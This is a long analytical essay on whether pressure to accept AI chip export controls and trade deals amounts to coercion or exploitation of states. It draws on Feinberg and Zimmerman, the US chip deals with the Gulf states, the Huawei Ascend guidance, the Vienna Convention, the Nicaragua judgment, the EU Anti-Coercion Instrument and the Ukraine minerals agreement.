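Buying from Huawei is also risky. In May 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security warned that companies using certain Huawei Ascend chips could be breaking American export rules, even outside the United States, because Huawei had probably made the chips with American technology. South Korean start-ups such as FuriosaAI and Rebellions design chips for running models that are already trained. But they depend on American design software, so Washington could probably restrict sales of their chips through the Foreign Direct Product Rule.

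Whether a country can reasonably refuse depends partly on what it wants the chips for. Schools, hospitals and offices can use foreign models over the internet, or download open Chinese models and run the smaller ones on modest hardware. A country that plans to make money by hosting data centres has no such substitute. Giving up that plan could be very costly, but it is hard to argue that asking a country to forgo a new industry is unfair. That argument is stronger if the data centres already exist and employ people.

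A state threatened with a tariff can more easily refuse if it can sell elsewhere. The United States bought only about 12% of Brazil's exports, and Brazil's total exports rose in 2025 even as its sales to America fell. In November 2025 Washington dropped the extra tariff on Brazilian beef and coffee, which had become more expensive for American shoppers. Lesotho, a small and poor country in southern Africa, was far more exposed. Its exports to the United States, mostly clothing, were worth over a tenth of its national income when Washington announced a 50% tariff on them in April 2025. Malaysia was exposed to both tariffs and restrictions on chips, because it exports a lot of electronics and hosts data centres that run on American chips.

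The time a state has to find alternatives can matter as much as money. In July 2025, the EU had less than three weeks between the threat of a 30% tariff and its planned start. Exporters can seldom find new customers that quickly, and a new chip factory takes years to build. By contrast, when Britain decided in 2020 to remove Huawei equipment from its 5G networks, it gave its telecom companies until the end of 2027. A state that sets a deadline much shorter than its partner needs to find another supplier, as the company Austin did to Loral, takes away an alternative the partner would otherwise have had.

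Whether a refusal is reasonable also depends on what other governments intend to do, because a refusal that would be reckless alone may be sensible if others join it. In *NFIB*, for example, twenty-six US states sued together. Countries that supply something the controls can't work without, such as the Netherlands and Japan with their chip-making machines, are in the best position to refuse together, because buyers can get around American controls if these countries stay out. Countries that only buy chips have less to bargain with, because a group of suppliers can do without any one of them. A government's claim that it had no choice is weaker if it never asked its neighbours what they would do.

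The last question is who inside the country would bear the losses from refusing. A loss of one per cent of national income may be bearable if the government spreads it around. Brazil set up credit lines worth 30 billion reais for the exporters that the tariff hit. A rich government that could compensate its exporters in the same way, but would rather sign, has a reasonable alternative to signing even if the exporters themselves do not. Lesotho could not afford anything comparable. The garment industry is its largest private employer, so the losses from defying Washington would have fallen on factory workers with few other jobs to go to. Losing the American market could have left them unable to meet the basic needs that Olsaretti had in mind.

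## Offers that exploit need or follow the closing of alternatives

A government can accept AI controls without anyone threatening it. Another state may propose to supply chips or military protection that the government wants, on condition that it accepts the controls, and the deal leaves it better off than before. This is an offer under the definitions used so far, and the usual view since Nozick has been that only threats coerce. But some recipients need help so badly that they would accept almost any terms, and sometimes the proposer helped to create that need.

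### The millionaire and the sick child

In *Harm to Self*, the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg (1986) imagined a poor woman whose child will die without expensive surgery. A millionaire offers to pay for it if she becomes his mistress for a time.

There is a simple argument that the millionaire does not coerce the woman. He threatens no harm. If she refuses, the child will die, but that would be no more his doing than that of any other rich person who could have paid and didn't. Feinberg compared her options to a railway. The millionaire adds a new track and leaves every old line open, so she can do everything she could do before and one thing more. His offer therefore increases her freedom, which coercion would reduce.

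The opposing case compares her choice with one made under threat. If a gunman pointed a pistol at the child and made the same demand, she would face the same two outcomes and find his terms no more repugnant. The millionaire also intends to leave her no real choice. Feinberg concluded that the millionaire's offer increases her freedom overall but still coerces her into one particular act. He thought people find this paradoxical only because they assume an offer can't do both.

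This seems to make every attractive offer suspect, since people often say that they couldn't refuse one. Feinberg answered, much as Colburn later did, that an offer coerces only when the recipient sees the alternative as a great evil in itself. A college athlete who abandons his degree for a contract worth millions may find the offer overwhelming, but he would have been fine without it, so Feinberg considered the offer enticing rather than coercive.

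The pressure is hard to measure. The philosopher Alan Fuchs, whom Feinberg quoted, added more millionaires to the story. One would pay if the woman undressed for him, another if she kissed him, and another if she poured him a brandy. The numbers below are invented and stand for how bad each outcome would be for her.

| Demand | Cost of accepting | Cost of refusing | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Become his mistress | 40 | 100 | 60 |
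| Undress | 20 | 100 | 80 |
| Kiss him | 5 | 100 | 95 |
| Pour a brandy | 1 | 100 | 99 |

The gap is widest for the brandy, yet that offer hardly coerces her. The gap explains why nobody could expect her to refuse, but how far an offer coerces someone depends more on how much they must give up under the best option left to them. A government that badly needs chips and gets them by signing a control it half wanted anyway is like the woman with the decanter, because it has given up very little.

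The same pressure can leave consent valid for one purpose but not for another. Feinberg thought the woman's consent would protect the millionaire against a charge of rape, although it would not protect the gunman. But if she had promised to stay with the millionaire for good and left after the surgery, Feinberg thought she would owe him nothing for breaking the promise.

### The island factories

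Feinberg was partly answering Zimmerman, who thought the cause of the recipient's trouble was all-important. Zimmerman had proposed that an offer coerces if the recipient would strongly prefer some other feasible situation and the proposer is actively preventing the recipient from reaching it.

Suppose a factory owner kidnaps a worker and abandons him on an island beach. The jobs in the owner's factory on the island are far worse than those on the mainland. The next day the owner offers to keep the worker from starving if he takes one of them. In a second version, the owner of the island's only other factory, where the jobs are equally bad, reaches the worker first and makes the same offer, having had nothing to do with the kidnapping. In both cases the worker is better off accepting than starving, and the owner who makes the offer exploits him. Zimmerman held that only the kidnapper coerces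 him, because only the kidnapper put him where he had to accept.

The proposer can meet the condition without having caused the whole predicament. Someone who removes the lifejacket from a non-swimmer's boat, and later offers a rescue in return for that person's life savings, meets it even if the boat capsized by accident. Zimmerman was also inclined to say that a trader who quietly buys up all the penicillin and then sells it at an outrageous price coerces the sick. A trader who charges the same price after an accident destroys everyone else's stock only exploits them.

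Feinberg objected that "work or starve" sounds the same to the man on the beach whoever put him there. He and Zimmerman also disagreed about consent. Feinberg held that the recipient's consent is normally invalid if the proposer deliberately created the weakness, but often valid if the proposer merely found it. Zimmerman suspected that promises made to exploiters are often, perhaps always, as void as promises made under duress. A state that wants to go back on a deal with a mere exploiter therefore has a stronger case on Zimmerman's view than on Feinberg's, even though Zimmerman would not call the deal coerced.

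Lawrence Alexander raised a more serious difficulty in 1983, recounted in an encyclopedia entry also titled *Coercive Wage Offers*. Employers could hand over all their capital to their workers, who would much prefer that. Employers prevent it by keeping what they own, so every wage offer would count as coercive on Zimmerman's account. Zimmerman distinguished preventing from merely not helping, but admitted that some cases are hard to place. When steelworkers in Youngstown, Ohio, could not raise the money to buy the plant that its owner was closing, Zimmerman left open whether lenders had prevented their project or only declined to support it. The same doubt arises when a government won't let its companies sell chips abroad.

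Zimmerman was also unsure whether the proposer must intend to make the recipient vulnerable. He compared two prosecutors who charge a suspect with dealing heroin and then offer a lesser charge in return for cooperation. One has strong evidence and thinks of the bargain afterwards, while the other has a weak case and brings the charge to frighten the suspect into a deal. Only the second seemed to Zimmerman to make a coercive offer, though both created the danger they offered to relieve. Tretyakov (2018), in *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?*, applies a similar idea to laws that make a contract valid only in a certain form. Legislators adopt such rules to make contracts easier to prove in court, not to profit from people's weakness by removing their options.

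### Wages and markets

Zimmerman devised these conditions for the old debate over whether capitalist employers coerce their workers. Nozick had said that employers do not coerce workers who would otherwise go hungry, provided that everyone else acted within their rights. The political theorist C. B. Macpherson had said that they do, because workers with no capital have no choice about selling their labour. Zimmerman agreed that workers' lack of better alternatives matters, but thought it also matters whether employers keep them from those alternatives.

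Whether a wage offer prevents something better depends on whether one imagines removing a single employer's offer or the whole practice of offering the market wage. In a competitive market, a worker who lost one employer's offer would get the same wage elsewhere, so that employer prevents nothing, but a better arrangement might appear if the whole practice were removed. Zimmerman thought that early factory owners coerced their workers if village life was still possible and the owners blocked a return to it. He thought the same kind of offer would not have been coercive later, when workers had nothing better to go back to and socialism was not yet workable. Other writers, such as Ann Cudd, look for coercion in the structure of the economy and don't require any employer to intend it.

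The American law professor Robert Hale went much further in 1923. He argued that all private property coerces, because an owner can exclude everyone else and the state will enforce the exclusion. Critics of capitalism have recently revived the argument. Matt Zwolinski (2026), in *Are markets coercive?*, objects that it applies too broadly, since by the same reasoning a person who keeps both kidneys coerces the patient who needs one. He is equally dissatisfied with the libertarian reply that voluntary exchange never coerces, because it assumes that the existing distribution of property is just.

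His own proposal has two steps. The first is to ask whether one party's legally backed power narrows another's options. This is a question of fact, and in markets the answer is usually yes. The second is to ask how much this matters, which depends on the importance of the lost options, the alternatives that remain, and how directly one party controls the other. A company town with one employer and starvation wages does badly on all three, while a competitive labour market with unemployment insurance does fairly well.

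This approach suits chips better than a yes-or-no test does. A country can survive without advanced chips, but it has few other sellers, and export licences give foreign officials wide discretion over what it may buy and on what terms.

### Unfair terms, temptation and bad luck

Exploitation means taking unfair advantage of someone's weak position, and it can happen even when both sides gain and both consent. The island's other factory owner exploits workers without coercing them. In Feinberg's most relevant example, the weaker party is a government. During the First World War the United States urgently needed ships, and Bethlehem Steel agreed to build them on terms that gave it extraordinary profits and no risk. The Supreme Court later upheld the contract. Justice Felix Frankfurter dissented, arguing that the company had forced its terms on a government whose only alternative, taking over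 the shipyards, would have been too slow. On Zimmerman's test Bethlehem coerced no one, because it didn't start the war, but officials understandably resented it.

A claim of exploitation requires proof that the terms were unfair, and one party's weakness is not enough to prove this. Feinberg pointed out that a strong party and a weak one can make a fully voluntary agreement. Wertheimer later suggested asking what the price would have been in a competitive market, which at least gives the complainant something to measure.

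Temptation is a different problem. Ethics committees that review medical research worry that a large payment may lead poor volunteers to ignore the risks of a trial. The payment threatens nobody and may be generous, but it can impair their judgement. The danger should be smaller for cabinets, which have advisers and more time, but a leader who wants a prestigious project announced during a state visit may not consult the advisers or take the time.

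Dependence sometimes arises without anyone planning it. The philosopher Jeffrie Murphy thought that a man who borrows money because illness has ruined him must still repay it at a fair rate, since the lender didn't cause his bad luck. Feinberg accepted this but warned that apparent bad luck is often someone's doing. A chemical company that poisons a neighbourhood and then offers the residents a paltry sum for their houses can't treat the poisoning as mere bad luck. American firms lead in AI chips largely because they invested in them for decades. But Washington has also worked to keep Chinese firms from catching up, so it is responsible for part of the rest of the world's dependence on American chips.

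### What the Gulf states gave for their chips

In 2025 the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia negotiated for advanced American chips. The table lists the main terms as the White House and the Commerce Department announced them.

| Deal | From the United States | From the Gulf state |
|---|---|---|
| UAE, May 2025 | A path to buying advanced American chips, and backing for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi | Investment in American data centres at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE; national security rules closer to American ones; strong protection against diversion |
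| Saudi Arabia, November 2025 | Access to advanced American AI systems; a Strategic Defense Agreement; approval to buy F-35 fighters and nearly 300 tanks | An investment pledge raised from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion; money towards American defence costs; protection of American technology from foreign influence |

The UAE also signed a letter of intent on defence cooperation in the same week as its AI deal. On 19 November 2025, the day after the Saudi announcements, the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips, or their equivalent, to each of G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements.

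The proposals left neither government worse off than it had been the day before. But since October 2023 Washington had required licences for advanced chips going to both countries, because it feared that the chips or their computing power would reach China. Nvidia was keen to sell, and the Gulf companies would surely have preferred to buy on ordinary commercial terms. Such sales were feasible and the American government stood in the way, which satisfies both of Zimmerman's conditions in their final form.

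The result changes if the proposer must also have created the obstacle in order to profit from it. The Biden administration imposed the licence requirement well over a year before the Trump administration asked for investment in return for relief, so Washington looks more like the prosecutor who had a strong case and later saw a use for the charge. Its security demands also address the danger that justified the licences, but the UAE's promise to pay for equally large data centres in America does nothing to stop a Chinese company from using a chip in Abu Dhabi.

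Feinberg's test gives a firmer answer. Both countries are rich and would have stayed rich without the chips, so they were choosing between a good outcome and a better one. The defence terms are different, because an attack is a great evil. In 2019 drones and missiles hit Saudi Arabia's main oil-processing plant. If Washington had made its protection depend on AI controls, the Saudi government would have been closer to the mother's position. No public evidence shows that Washington did this. The White House announced the AI and defence agreements together, but its summary of the defence agreement contains no promise to fight for Saudi Arabia.

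The charge that Washington exploited the Gulf states looks weak. Buyers in Britain or Japan need no licence for the same chips and make no matching investment, so the UAE did pay more than it would have in a competitive market. But its investments should earn a return, its state funds were already looking for such projects, and some critics in Washington thought the United States had given away too much.

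Temptation is a better reason for concern, because some of the drawbacks come later. Each approval covers a limited number of chips, so a buyer needs a new one for every expansion, and the conditions can change after it has built its data centres. In November 2026 Washington announced that data centres anywhere in the world would need an American licence to provide large volumes of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China and several other countries, according to CNA's *China slams new US chip curbs, vows 'necessary measures'* (2026). A Gulf state that had hoped to rent computing power to customers from rival countries now needs American approval to serve some of them.

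### Warning buyers off Huawei

On 13 May 2025, while Trump was in Riyadh, the US Bureau of Industry and Security issued a warning about Huawei's Ascend chips. Its press release first said that using certain Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" would violate American export controls. The bureau later deleted those words, according to Export Compliance Daily's *China Threatens Legal Action on Firms Complying With US Guidance on Huawei* (2025). The revised release, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), refers only to "alerting industry to the risks" of using advanced Chinese chips.

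The penalties remained after the wording was softened. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), which the release announced, names three Ascend models and notifies companies "in the United States and abroad" that using such chips without the bureau's authorisation could lead to imprisonment, fines or loss of export privileges. It makes an exception for anyone who obtains a chip solely to test what it can do. The bureau reasons that Chinese companies probably needed American licences to design and make the chips, and that if they had none, the chips were probably produced in violation of American law. It does not claim to have proved that Huawei broke the law.

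That "probably" is enough to trigger the prohibition, which bars people from buying, using, financing, storing or servicing an item if they know that someone has broken American export rules in connection with it. Knowledge includes being aware that a violation is highly probable, so by publishing its view the bureau made it very hard for any buyer to plead ignorance. *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use* (Lichtenbaum, 2025) traces the technique to 2022, when the bureau listed aircraft that had flown into Russia in apparent breach of its rules, so that anyone who serviced them risked punishment. Lichtenbaum, who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, reports that officials told industry groups that, under the Huawei guidance, even supplying a part for someone else to put in a server with such a chip could be an offence. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for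 that reading unclear.

China responded on 21 May that anyone who helped carry out the American measures might be violating its law against foreign sanctions, so a Gulf company choosing chips faced possible penalties from both countries.

There is a serious security case for the warning. If Huawei can evade American restrictions on chip-making technology and then sell the resulting chips freely, foreign customers will fund its next generation of chips. For a similar reason, most countries punish people who knowingly buy stolen goods, since theft is profitable only if someone will buy what was stolen. A government that believes its controls protect lives has good reason to discourage the trade.

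The comparison has limits. Nearly every country forbids theft, but a Saudi company that installs a Chinese chip in Riyadh may break no law except an American one, which Saudi Arabia never accepted. American companies also sell the competing chips. According to Lichtenbaum, the bureau aimed to deter companies from using Chinese chips in place of American-designed ones. In the press release, the bureau gave maintaining "global AI dominance" as a purpose. Commercial and security motives are hard to separate because officials regard American market share as a security interest in itself.

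The sale of American chips may be an offer, but Washington's warning against using Huawei's chips is a threat to companies that would otherwise buy them, because it makes that choice worse. The threat to cut off supply is easier to defend than the threat of fines or prison. Washington can plausibly say that it owes nobody American technology, so it may stop supplying a company that uses Huawei's. Fining or imprisoning people for what they do in their own country with a Chinese product needs a much better justification than a probable breach of American rules by somebody else.

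Zimmerman's feasibility condition makes it hard to argue that the warning also made the Gulf offer coercive, even though the seller, as in the case of buying up the penicillin, reduced what buyers could get elsewhere. Bloomberg reported in July 2025 that Huawei was offering Gulf customers only a few thousand older Ascend chips, a small fraction of what Washington approved in November. G42 had also been giving up Chinese hardware since 2023 to reassure its American partners. Without the warning, the Gulf states would probably have signed the same deals.

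The answer changes if one imagines away all American chip controls, not just this warning, as Zimmerman did with the market wage. Huawei could then have bought the best chip-making machines and might have had far more to sell. But Washington imposed those controls to hold back China, and weakening the Gulf's bargaining position was at most a convenient side effect. Without evidence that officials had the Gulf in mind, it makes more sense to say that the United States benefited from the shortage of rivals than that it coerced its customers by creating that shortage.

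A country with a genuine Huawei offer would have a better complaint, and such countries may become more common. Huawei was considering deploying its Ascend chips in Latin America, its cloud chief for the region said in a June report (Patrick 2026, *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*). By September Malaysia was weighing Huawei's chips for a $494 million state AI project, despite a US warning (Stan 2026, *Malaysia weighs Huawei AI chips despite a US warning*). The warning had made that option less attractive but had not ruled it out.

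## How international law treats agreement under economic pressure

A government that accepted AI controls under pressure may later want to escape them. Loral escaped its agreement with Austin because New York courts treat some commercial pressure as duress. International law's rules on duress are much narrower. They cover armed force against a state and personal threats against its negotiators, but most lawyers think they don't cover pressure through tariffs or export licences.

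### Threats to the negotiator and threats to the state

The rules are in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which a UN conference adopted in 1969. It took effect on 27 January 1980, according to the Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1980). The United States signed it but never ratified it. Many of its rules, including the one on force, bind every state anyway as customary law, meaning practices that states follow because they regard them as obligatory.

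Under Article 51, a state's consent has no legal effect if it was obtained by acts or threats directed against its representative, according to the wording reproduced by AALCO, a legal organisation of Asian and African governments. The International Law Commission, the UN body that drafted the Convention, had in mind events such as German officials bullying President Emil Hácha in Berlin in 1939 into signing Czech lands over as a German protectorate. The Commission's commentary (United Nations, 1971) extends the rule to threats to expose a negotiator's private indiscretion or to harm a relative. Article 51 does not cover a trade minister who signs because they are terrified of what a tariff will do to the country's factories, since the threat affects the minister only as an official.

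Under Article 52, a treaty is void if one state coerced another into it by threatening or using force in violation of the principles of international law embodied in the UN Charter. Until the First World War, lawyers considered treaties obtained by force valid, so a peace treaty bound the loser. The League of Nations Covenant, the 1928 Pact of Paris and the Charter made aggressive war unlawful, and by 1966 the Commission thought the new rule was already law. It refused to apply the rule retroactively, so treaties obtained by force under the older law remained valid.

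A state that signed a treaty because of fraud, a serious mistake or a bribed negotiator may choose whether to challenge its validity, but coercion makes the treaty void from the beginning, whatever the victim prefers. The Commission wanted a state that had escaped the threat to decide as an equal whether to make a new treaty on the same terms. The Convention also forbids the victim to keep the clauses it likes and discard the rest. Because these consequences are severe, governments had good reason to limit the grounds for claiming coercion.

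Allegations of armed force also need evidence. When Britain took Iceland to the International Court of Justice (ICJ) over fishing limits in 1972, Iceland replied that it had made the relevant agreement in 1961 while the Royal Navy was using force against it. The judges agreed that force makes an agreement void, but in 1973 they declined to consider "a vague general charge unfortified by evidence in its favour". One dissenter, Luis Padilla Nervo, thought the navy's mere presence in the disputed waters could have been enough pressure. A state would therefore have little chance of voiding an agreement if its only evidence of pressure were a minister's memory of an uncomfortable telephone call about chip licences.

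### The phrase that nineteen states wanted

Members of the Commission had already disagreed about economic pressure. Some wanted the article to cover "a threat to strangle the economy of a country", but the majority limited it to force and left the precise scope of that term to later practice. The Commission was also responding to jurists who feared that governments would falsely claim coercion to escape inconvenient treaties, and that the rule would be useless because the threat used to get a treaty signed would also be enough to get it carried out. The second concern applies well to chips, since a supplier strong enough to make a state sign can usually make it comply.

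Many newer states wanted the draft to cover economic or political pressure too. A majority on a sub-committee of the Asian-African legal body now called AALCO favoured this addition. In the General Assembly's legal committee, one delegation argued that such pressure was no less common or dangerous than force, according to United Nations minutes.

At the Vienna conference in May 1968, nineteen states proposed that "force" should include "economic or political pressure". They included Algeria, India, Iran, Kenya, Pakistan, Bolivia and Yugoslavia. Eight of the nineteen had become independent in the 1960s. Western governments insisted that the word meant only armed force. After two days of debate, the Netherlands asked for time for private talks, and on 7 May it presented a separate declaration condemning economic and political coercion. The committee adopted the declaration without a formal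 vote, and the nineteen did not press their amendment.

The committee also rejected two proposals that would have made Article 52 harder to use. One, from Japan and South Vietnam, would have made a treaty void only if someone had reported the force to the UN and the UN had failed to stop it. It lost by 55 votes to 2. The other, from the government in Taipei, which then represented China, would have required a state under coercion to suspend negotiations and take the case to the UN at the first opportunity. It lost by 44 votes to 2. A state that signs without protest therefore doesn't forfeit its claim, at least where the threat was of force.

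The final text of the declaration, which the United Nations (1969) annexed to the conference's Final Act, "solemnly condemns" pressure in any form, "whether military, political, or economic", that a state uses to coerce another into any act relating to the conclusion of a treaty. It sets no consequence for such pressure. It is also circular, since it condemns only pressure that violates "sovereign equality" and "freedom of consent", and the conference never defined which kinds do. A year later, the General Assembly adopted the *1970 Declaration on Principles of International Law Concerning Friendly Relations* (United Nations, 1970), which recalls a duty to refrain from economic coercion aimed at a state's political independence but also sets no consequence for treaties.

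Some lawyers still think that economic pressure can amount to force, an argument set out in Just Security's *Negotiations at Gunpoint* (2025). Hersch Lauterpacht, who wrote an early draft of the rule in Article 52, thought that cutting off a country's imports until it starved could be a kind of physical compulsion. Article 52 also refers to the principles embodied in the UN Charter, which include sovereign equality as well as the ban on armed force. On this view, economic pressure invalidates a treaty only when it is as grave as a military attack.

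The argument from the Charter's "principles" is weaker than it looks, because the Commission explained that it referred to the principles of the Charter, and not to the Charter alone, to make clear that the rule also bound states outside the UN. The starvation example is stronger. A blockade that starves a population would trouble almost any reader of Article 52, but a shortage of advanced chips is far less severe.

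### Nicaragua and the freedom to stop trading

International law also addresses pressure directly, whether or not it leads to a treaty. States may not intervene in one another's internal or external affairs, and the leading statement of that rule is in the ICJ's 1986 judgment in *Nicaragua v. United States*.

Nicaragua's left-wing government had complained that the United States was arming rebels, known as the contras, and mining its harbours. The judges held that intervention is unlawful when it uses coercion to influence matters that each state may decide freely, such as its economic system or foreign policy. They called coercion "the very essence of" prohibited intervention and said it was particularly obvious in the use of force. They found that the United States had broken the rule by supporting the contras.

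Nicaragua had also complained about economic measures. The United States had stopped its aid in 1981, cut Nicaragua's sugar import quota by 90% in 1983 and imposed a full trade embargo in May 1985. The judges said, in a single sentence and without giving reasons, that they could not regard these measures as unlawful intervention. In their view a state is "not bound to continue particular trade relations longer than it sees fit" unless it has a treaty commitment or some other specific legal duty. The embargo did break a treaty commitment, because the United States had signed a treaty of friendship and commerce with Nicaragua in 1956.

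The judgment is the closest international law comes to choosing a baseline. It entitles a state only to the trade its treaties promise, however long the state has been buying and selling. This is the moral baseline, except that only written promises count. The embargo broke such a promise, yet the judges did not find it to be unlawful intervention, so they evidently required something more. They ruled only on the measures in front of them, which leaves room to argue that harsher ones would be unlawful intervention. Still, a government whose supplier stops selling it AI chips would have to explain why its case is worse than a total embargo by its largest neighbour.

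A state is clearly free to decide whether to adopt export controls, unless it has already promised otherwise. Pressure to adopt AI controls therefore meets the first half of the test, and any legal dispute would be about coercion, which the judges did not define.

### Extortion and control

Marko Milanovic, a professor of international law, tried to define coercion in a 2023 article in the *American Journal of International Law*. He argued that lawyers use the word for two different things. In coercion as extortion, a state demands a concession and threatens or inflicts harm to get it, so that the victim changes its mind about what is worth doing. In coercion as control, a state deprives the victim of the ability to make the choice at all. For example, a government that threatens sanctions unless another state changes its election law is using extortion. A government whose hackers alter the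 other state's vote count is using control, even if it never demanded anything.

The extortion form of coercion depends on the difference between threats and offers because it requires harm, which is a loss measured against a baseline. Lawyers who adopt Milanovic's account therefore face the dispute about which baseline to use. In the invented chip example, whether the large state is extorting depends on whether its sales would otherwise have continued. The *Nicaragua* judgment suggests that lawyers would look first at legal entitlements. That makes extortion hard to establish over chips and easier over tariffs above a promised ceiling.

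Coercion as control needs no baseline, because the victim has received no proposal to weigh. It resembles Anderson's account of coercion as the power to prevent, but without the emphasis on violence. Coercion as control fits few dealings over AI controls, since a state that wants another's agreement must leave the other a choice. The closest case may be the licensing of ASML's older machines, and even there the Dutch parliament remained free to legislate against the American rule and accept the consequences.

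The two forms also require different evidence. Someone alleging extortion has to show a demand and a link between the demand and the harm. This is easy when an American order names the concession sought, but almost impossible when licence approvals are quietly delayed. Someone alleging control has to show what the pressured state could no longer do.

### The European definition

The European Union has written its own test. Its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation that came into force in December 2023, followed a quarrel in which China blocked Lithuanian goods after Lithuania let Taiwan open a representative office under the name "Taiwanese". Economic coercion exists under the regulation when all of these conditions hold:

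1. A country outside the EU acts.
2. It applies a measure affecting trade or investment, or threatens to.
3. Its purpose is to prevent a particular act by the EU or a member state, or to get one adopted, changed or withdrawn.
4. It thereby interferes in the legitimate sovereign choices of the EU or that member state.

EU institutions must then weigh how severe, broad and lasting the measure is, how far it encroaches on sovereignty, whether the country imposing it has a pattern of such interference, whether that country is acting on a legitimate, internationally recognised concern, and whether it first tried in good faith to settle the matter. The European Commission normally has four months to examine a case. Member states then decide by qualified majority whether coercion exists, and the EU can respond with its own tariffs or restrictions if talks fail.

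The definition is wider than the ICJ's because it covers measures that break no treaty, such as a lawful tariff. It also contains no baseline for distinguishing threats from offers. Read literally, it covers a foreign government that offers to cut a tariff if the EU changes a law, since that government has announced a trade measure in order to obtain an act. Only the fourth condition and the factor concerning pressure exclude ordinary bargaining, and officials have wide discretion over both.

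The table applies the test to four invented cases of American pressure on the EU.

| Pressure | Affects trade or investment? | Aimed at a particular act? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tariff on Dutch goods unless The Hague bans the repair of chip-making machines in China | Yes | Yes | Strong case for coercion |
| No extra AI chips until the EU adopts American-style security rules | Yes | Yes | Arguable, because the concern is recognised and the condition related to it |
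| A worldwide licence rule meant to stop chips reaching China | Yes | No | Not coercion |
| A hint that American troops might leave unless the EU excludes a Chinese supplier | No | Yes | Outside the definition |

The second case is close to what the EU accepted in its joint statement with Washington, so the EU would have trouble calling the condition coercion. In the last case, the protector's strongest means of pressure is neither trade nor investment, so the regulation does not help the allies most exposed to that pressure.

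Tariffs fit the regulation's definition of coercion best, yet the EU made its July 2025 deal without starting the procedure. A finding of coercion would have pushed it towards retaliation, which several member states feared more than the agreed tariff. The absence of a formal finding is therefore poor evidence that nobody applied pressure. The regulation protects only the EU, and a similar law would do little for Cambodia or Malaysia, whose markets are too small to make retaliation frightening.

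### The argument over unequal treaties

In the nineteenth century Britain and other powers forced treaties on China, Japan and Korea. The Treaty of Nanking, which ended the First Opium War in 1842, gave Britain Hong Kong and opened Chinese ports. Later agreements fixed tariffs at low rates and exempted foreigners from local courts. Chinese writers called these agreements "unequal treaties", a phrase that is in use again.

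In January 2026 Ding's *Unequal Treaties Revisited* applied the idea of unequal treaties to the deals that President Trump announced with Malaysia and Cambodia in October 2025. Ding, a doctoral researcher at the University of Bern, sees the two countries as "connector states" that trade heavily with both America and China and so give each a route into the other's market. Ding objects to the lopsided terms as much as to the pressure. Cambodia promises not to challenge certain American tax breaks for exporters, either at the WTO or through its own duties, and the United States promises almost nothing in return on that point. Both agreements also have a chapter on economic and national security that draws the smaller country towards American policy on third countries.

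European complaints are similar. *From Cooperation to Anomie and Transaction in the Transatlantic Relationship* (2025), an essay in the *American Journal of International Law*, describes what the administration calls deal-making as "a strategy of coercion". It recalls that François Bayrou, then France's prime minister, likened the EU's July agreement to "submission".

The comparison with the nineteenth century combines two complaints that the law separates, that a treaty has one-sided terms and that a state obtained it by force. Article 52 covers only the second, so even a grossly one-sided treaty is valid if nobody used or threatened force to obtain it. If Britain obtained the Treaty of Nanking today as it did in 1842, Article 52 would make it void, and would do so even if its terms were fair. Ding accepts that Article 52, on its usual reading, does not reach the Malaysian and Cambodian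 deals, and that no recognised peremptory norm (a rule, like the ban on genocide, that no treaty can override) forbids one-sided trade terms. The argument is that the law has fallen behind, because states now use tariffs to apply the pressure they once applied with gunboats.

Defenders of the narrow rule argue from how states have always negotiated. Just Security, though critical of American conduct, acknowledges that states use their strengths in every treaty negotiation. A country joining the EU has to accept all of EU law, and a country joining the WTO has to open its markets to members who could otherwise keep it out. During the Second World War, the United States made aid to Britain conditional on a commitment to work against discriminatory trade, aimed partly at preferences within the British Empire. West Germany signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty after years of American pressure.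 If serious economic or political pressure made a treaty void, lawyers could challenge all of these agreements, and a government could escape a commitment just by pointing to the pressure its predecessor was under.

This is a strong argument against making such treaties automatically void, but a weaker one against allowing any remedy at all. Domestic courts can separate hard bargaining from duress, but only because a party can take the dispute to them. Few international courts have compulsory jurisdiction. Under the Convention, a dispute about Article 52 goes to a conciliation commission, whose findings are not binding, unless the parties agree to a stronger procedure. The United States hasn't accepted even conciliation. Without a court to apply it, a flexible test would mostly help strong states, which could claim they had been coerced and leave the other side with little way to contest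 it.

Ding considers other remedies. The General Assembly could ask the ICJ for an advisory opinion, but that would need a large coalition and would bind nobody. A complaint at the WTO would expose a small country to retaliation. The most promising question there is whether a member can sign away its right to complain, since WTO rulings also serve members outside the dispute. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) could coordinate its members' positions, but they have already given up most of the advantage by signing one at a time. The unequal treaties of the nineteenth century mostly ended in renegotiation after the weaker side had gained strength or allies. Japan recovered control of its tariffs in 1911, and China began to do so in 1928.

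### The Ukraine minerals agreement

Ukraine is the hardest case for the narrow rule, because it was fighting off an invasion when the United States pressed it for a share of its mineral wealth. According to a Just Security account written before the two countries signed, Ukraine had first proposed cooperation on minerals. In February 2025 the American Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, demanded half of Ukraine's rare earth minerals as payment for past aid and wanted an immediate signature. President Zelenskyy refused. He also refused the next draft, which required Ukraine to pay resource revenues into a fund under full American financial control until the fund reached $500 billion. American officials reportedly threatened to cut off Starlink, the satellite internet service on which Ukraine's army relied.

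In early March Washington suspended military aid and stopped sharing intelligence. Keith Kellogg, Trump's envoy, compared the suspension to hitting a mule across the nose with a plank to get its attention. Aid and intelligence sharing resumed about a week later, after Ukraine accepted an American ceasefire proposal. The two governments signed an agreement on 30 April 2025, and Ukraine's parliament ratified it in May with no votes against.

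Kılavuz's *Coercion and Consequences* calls the agreement's validity "highly questionable" because a country that had resisted returned to negotiations once its military aid was threatened. Just Security describes two ways to reach the same conclusion. One is to read "force" broadly, so that withholding essential help from a country fighting for survival is equivalent to armed attack. This is probably the strongest possible case for the broad reading, because the country risked military defeat.

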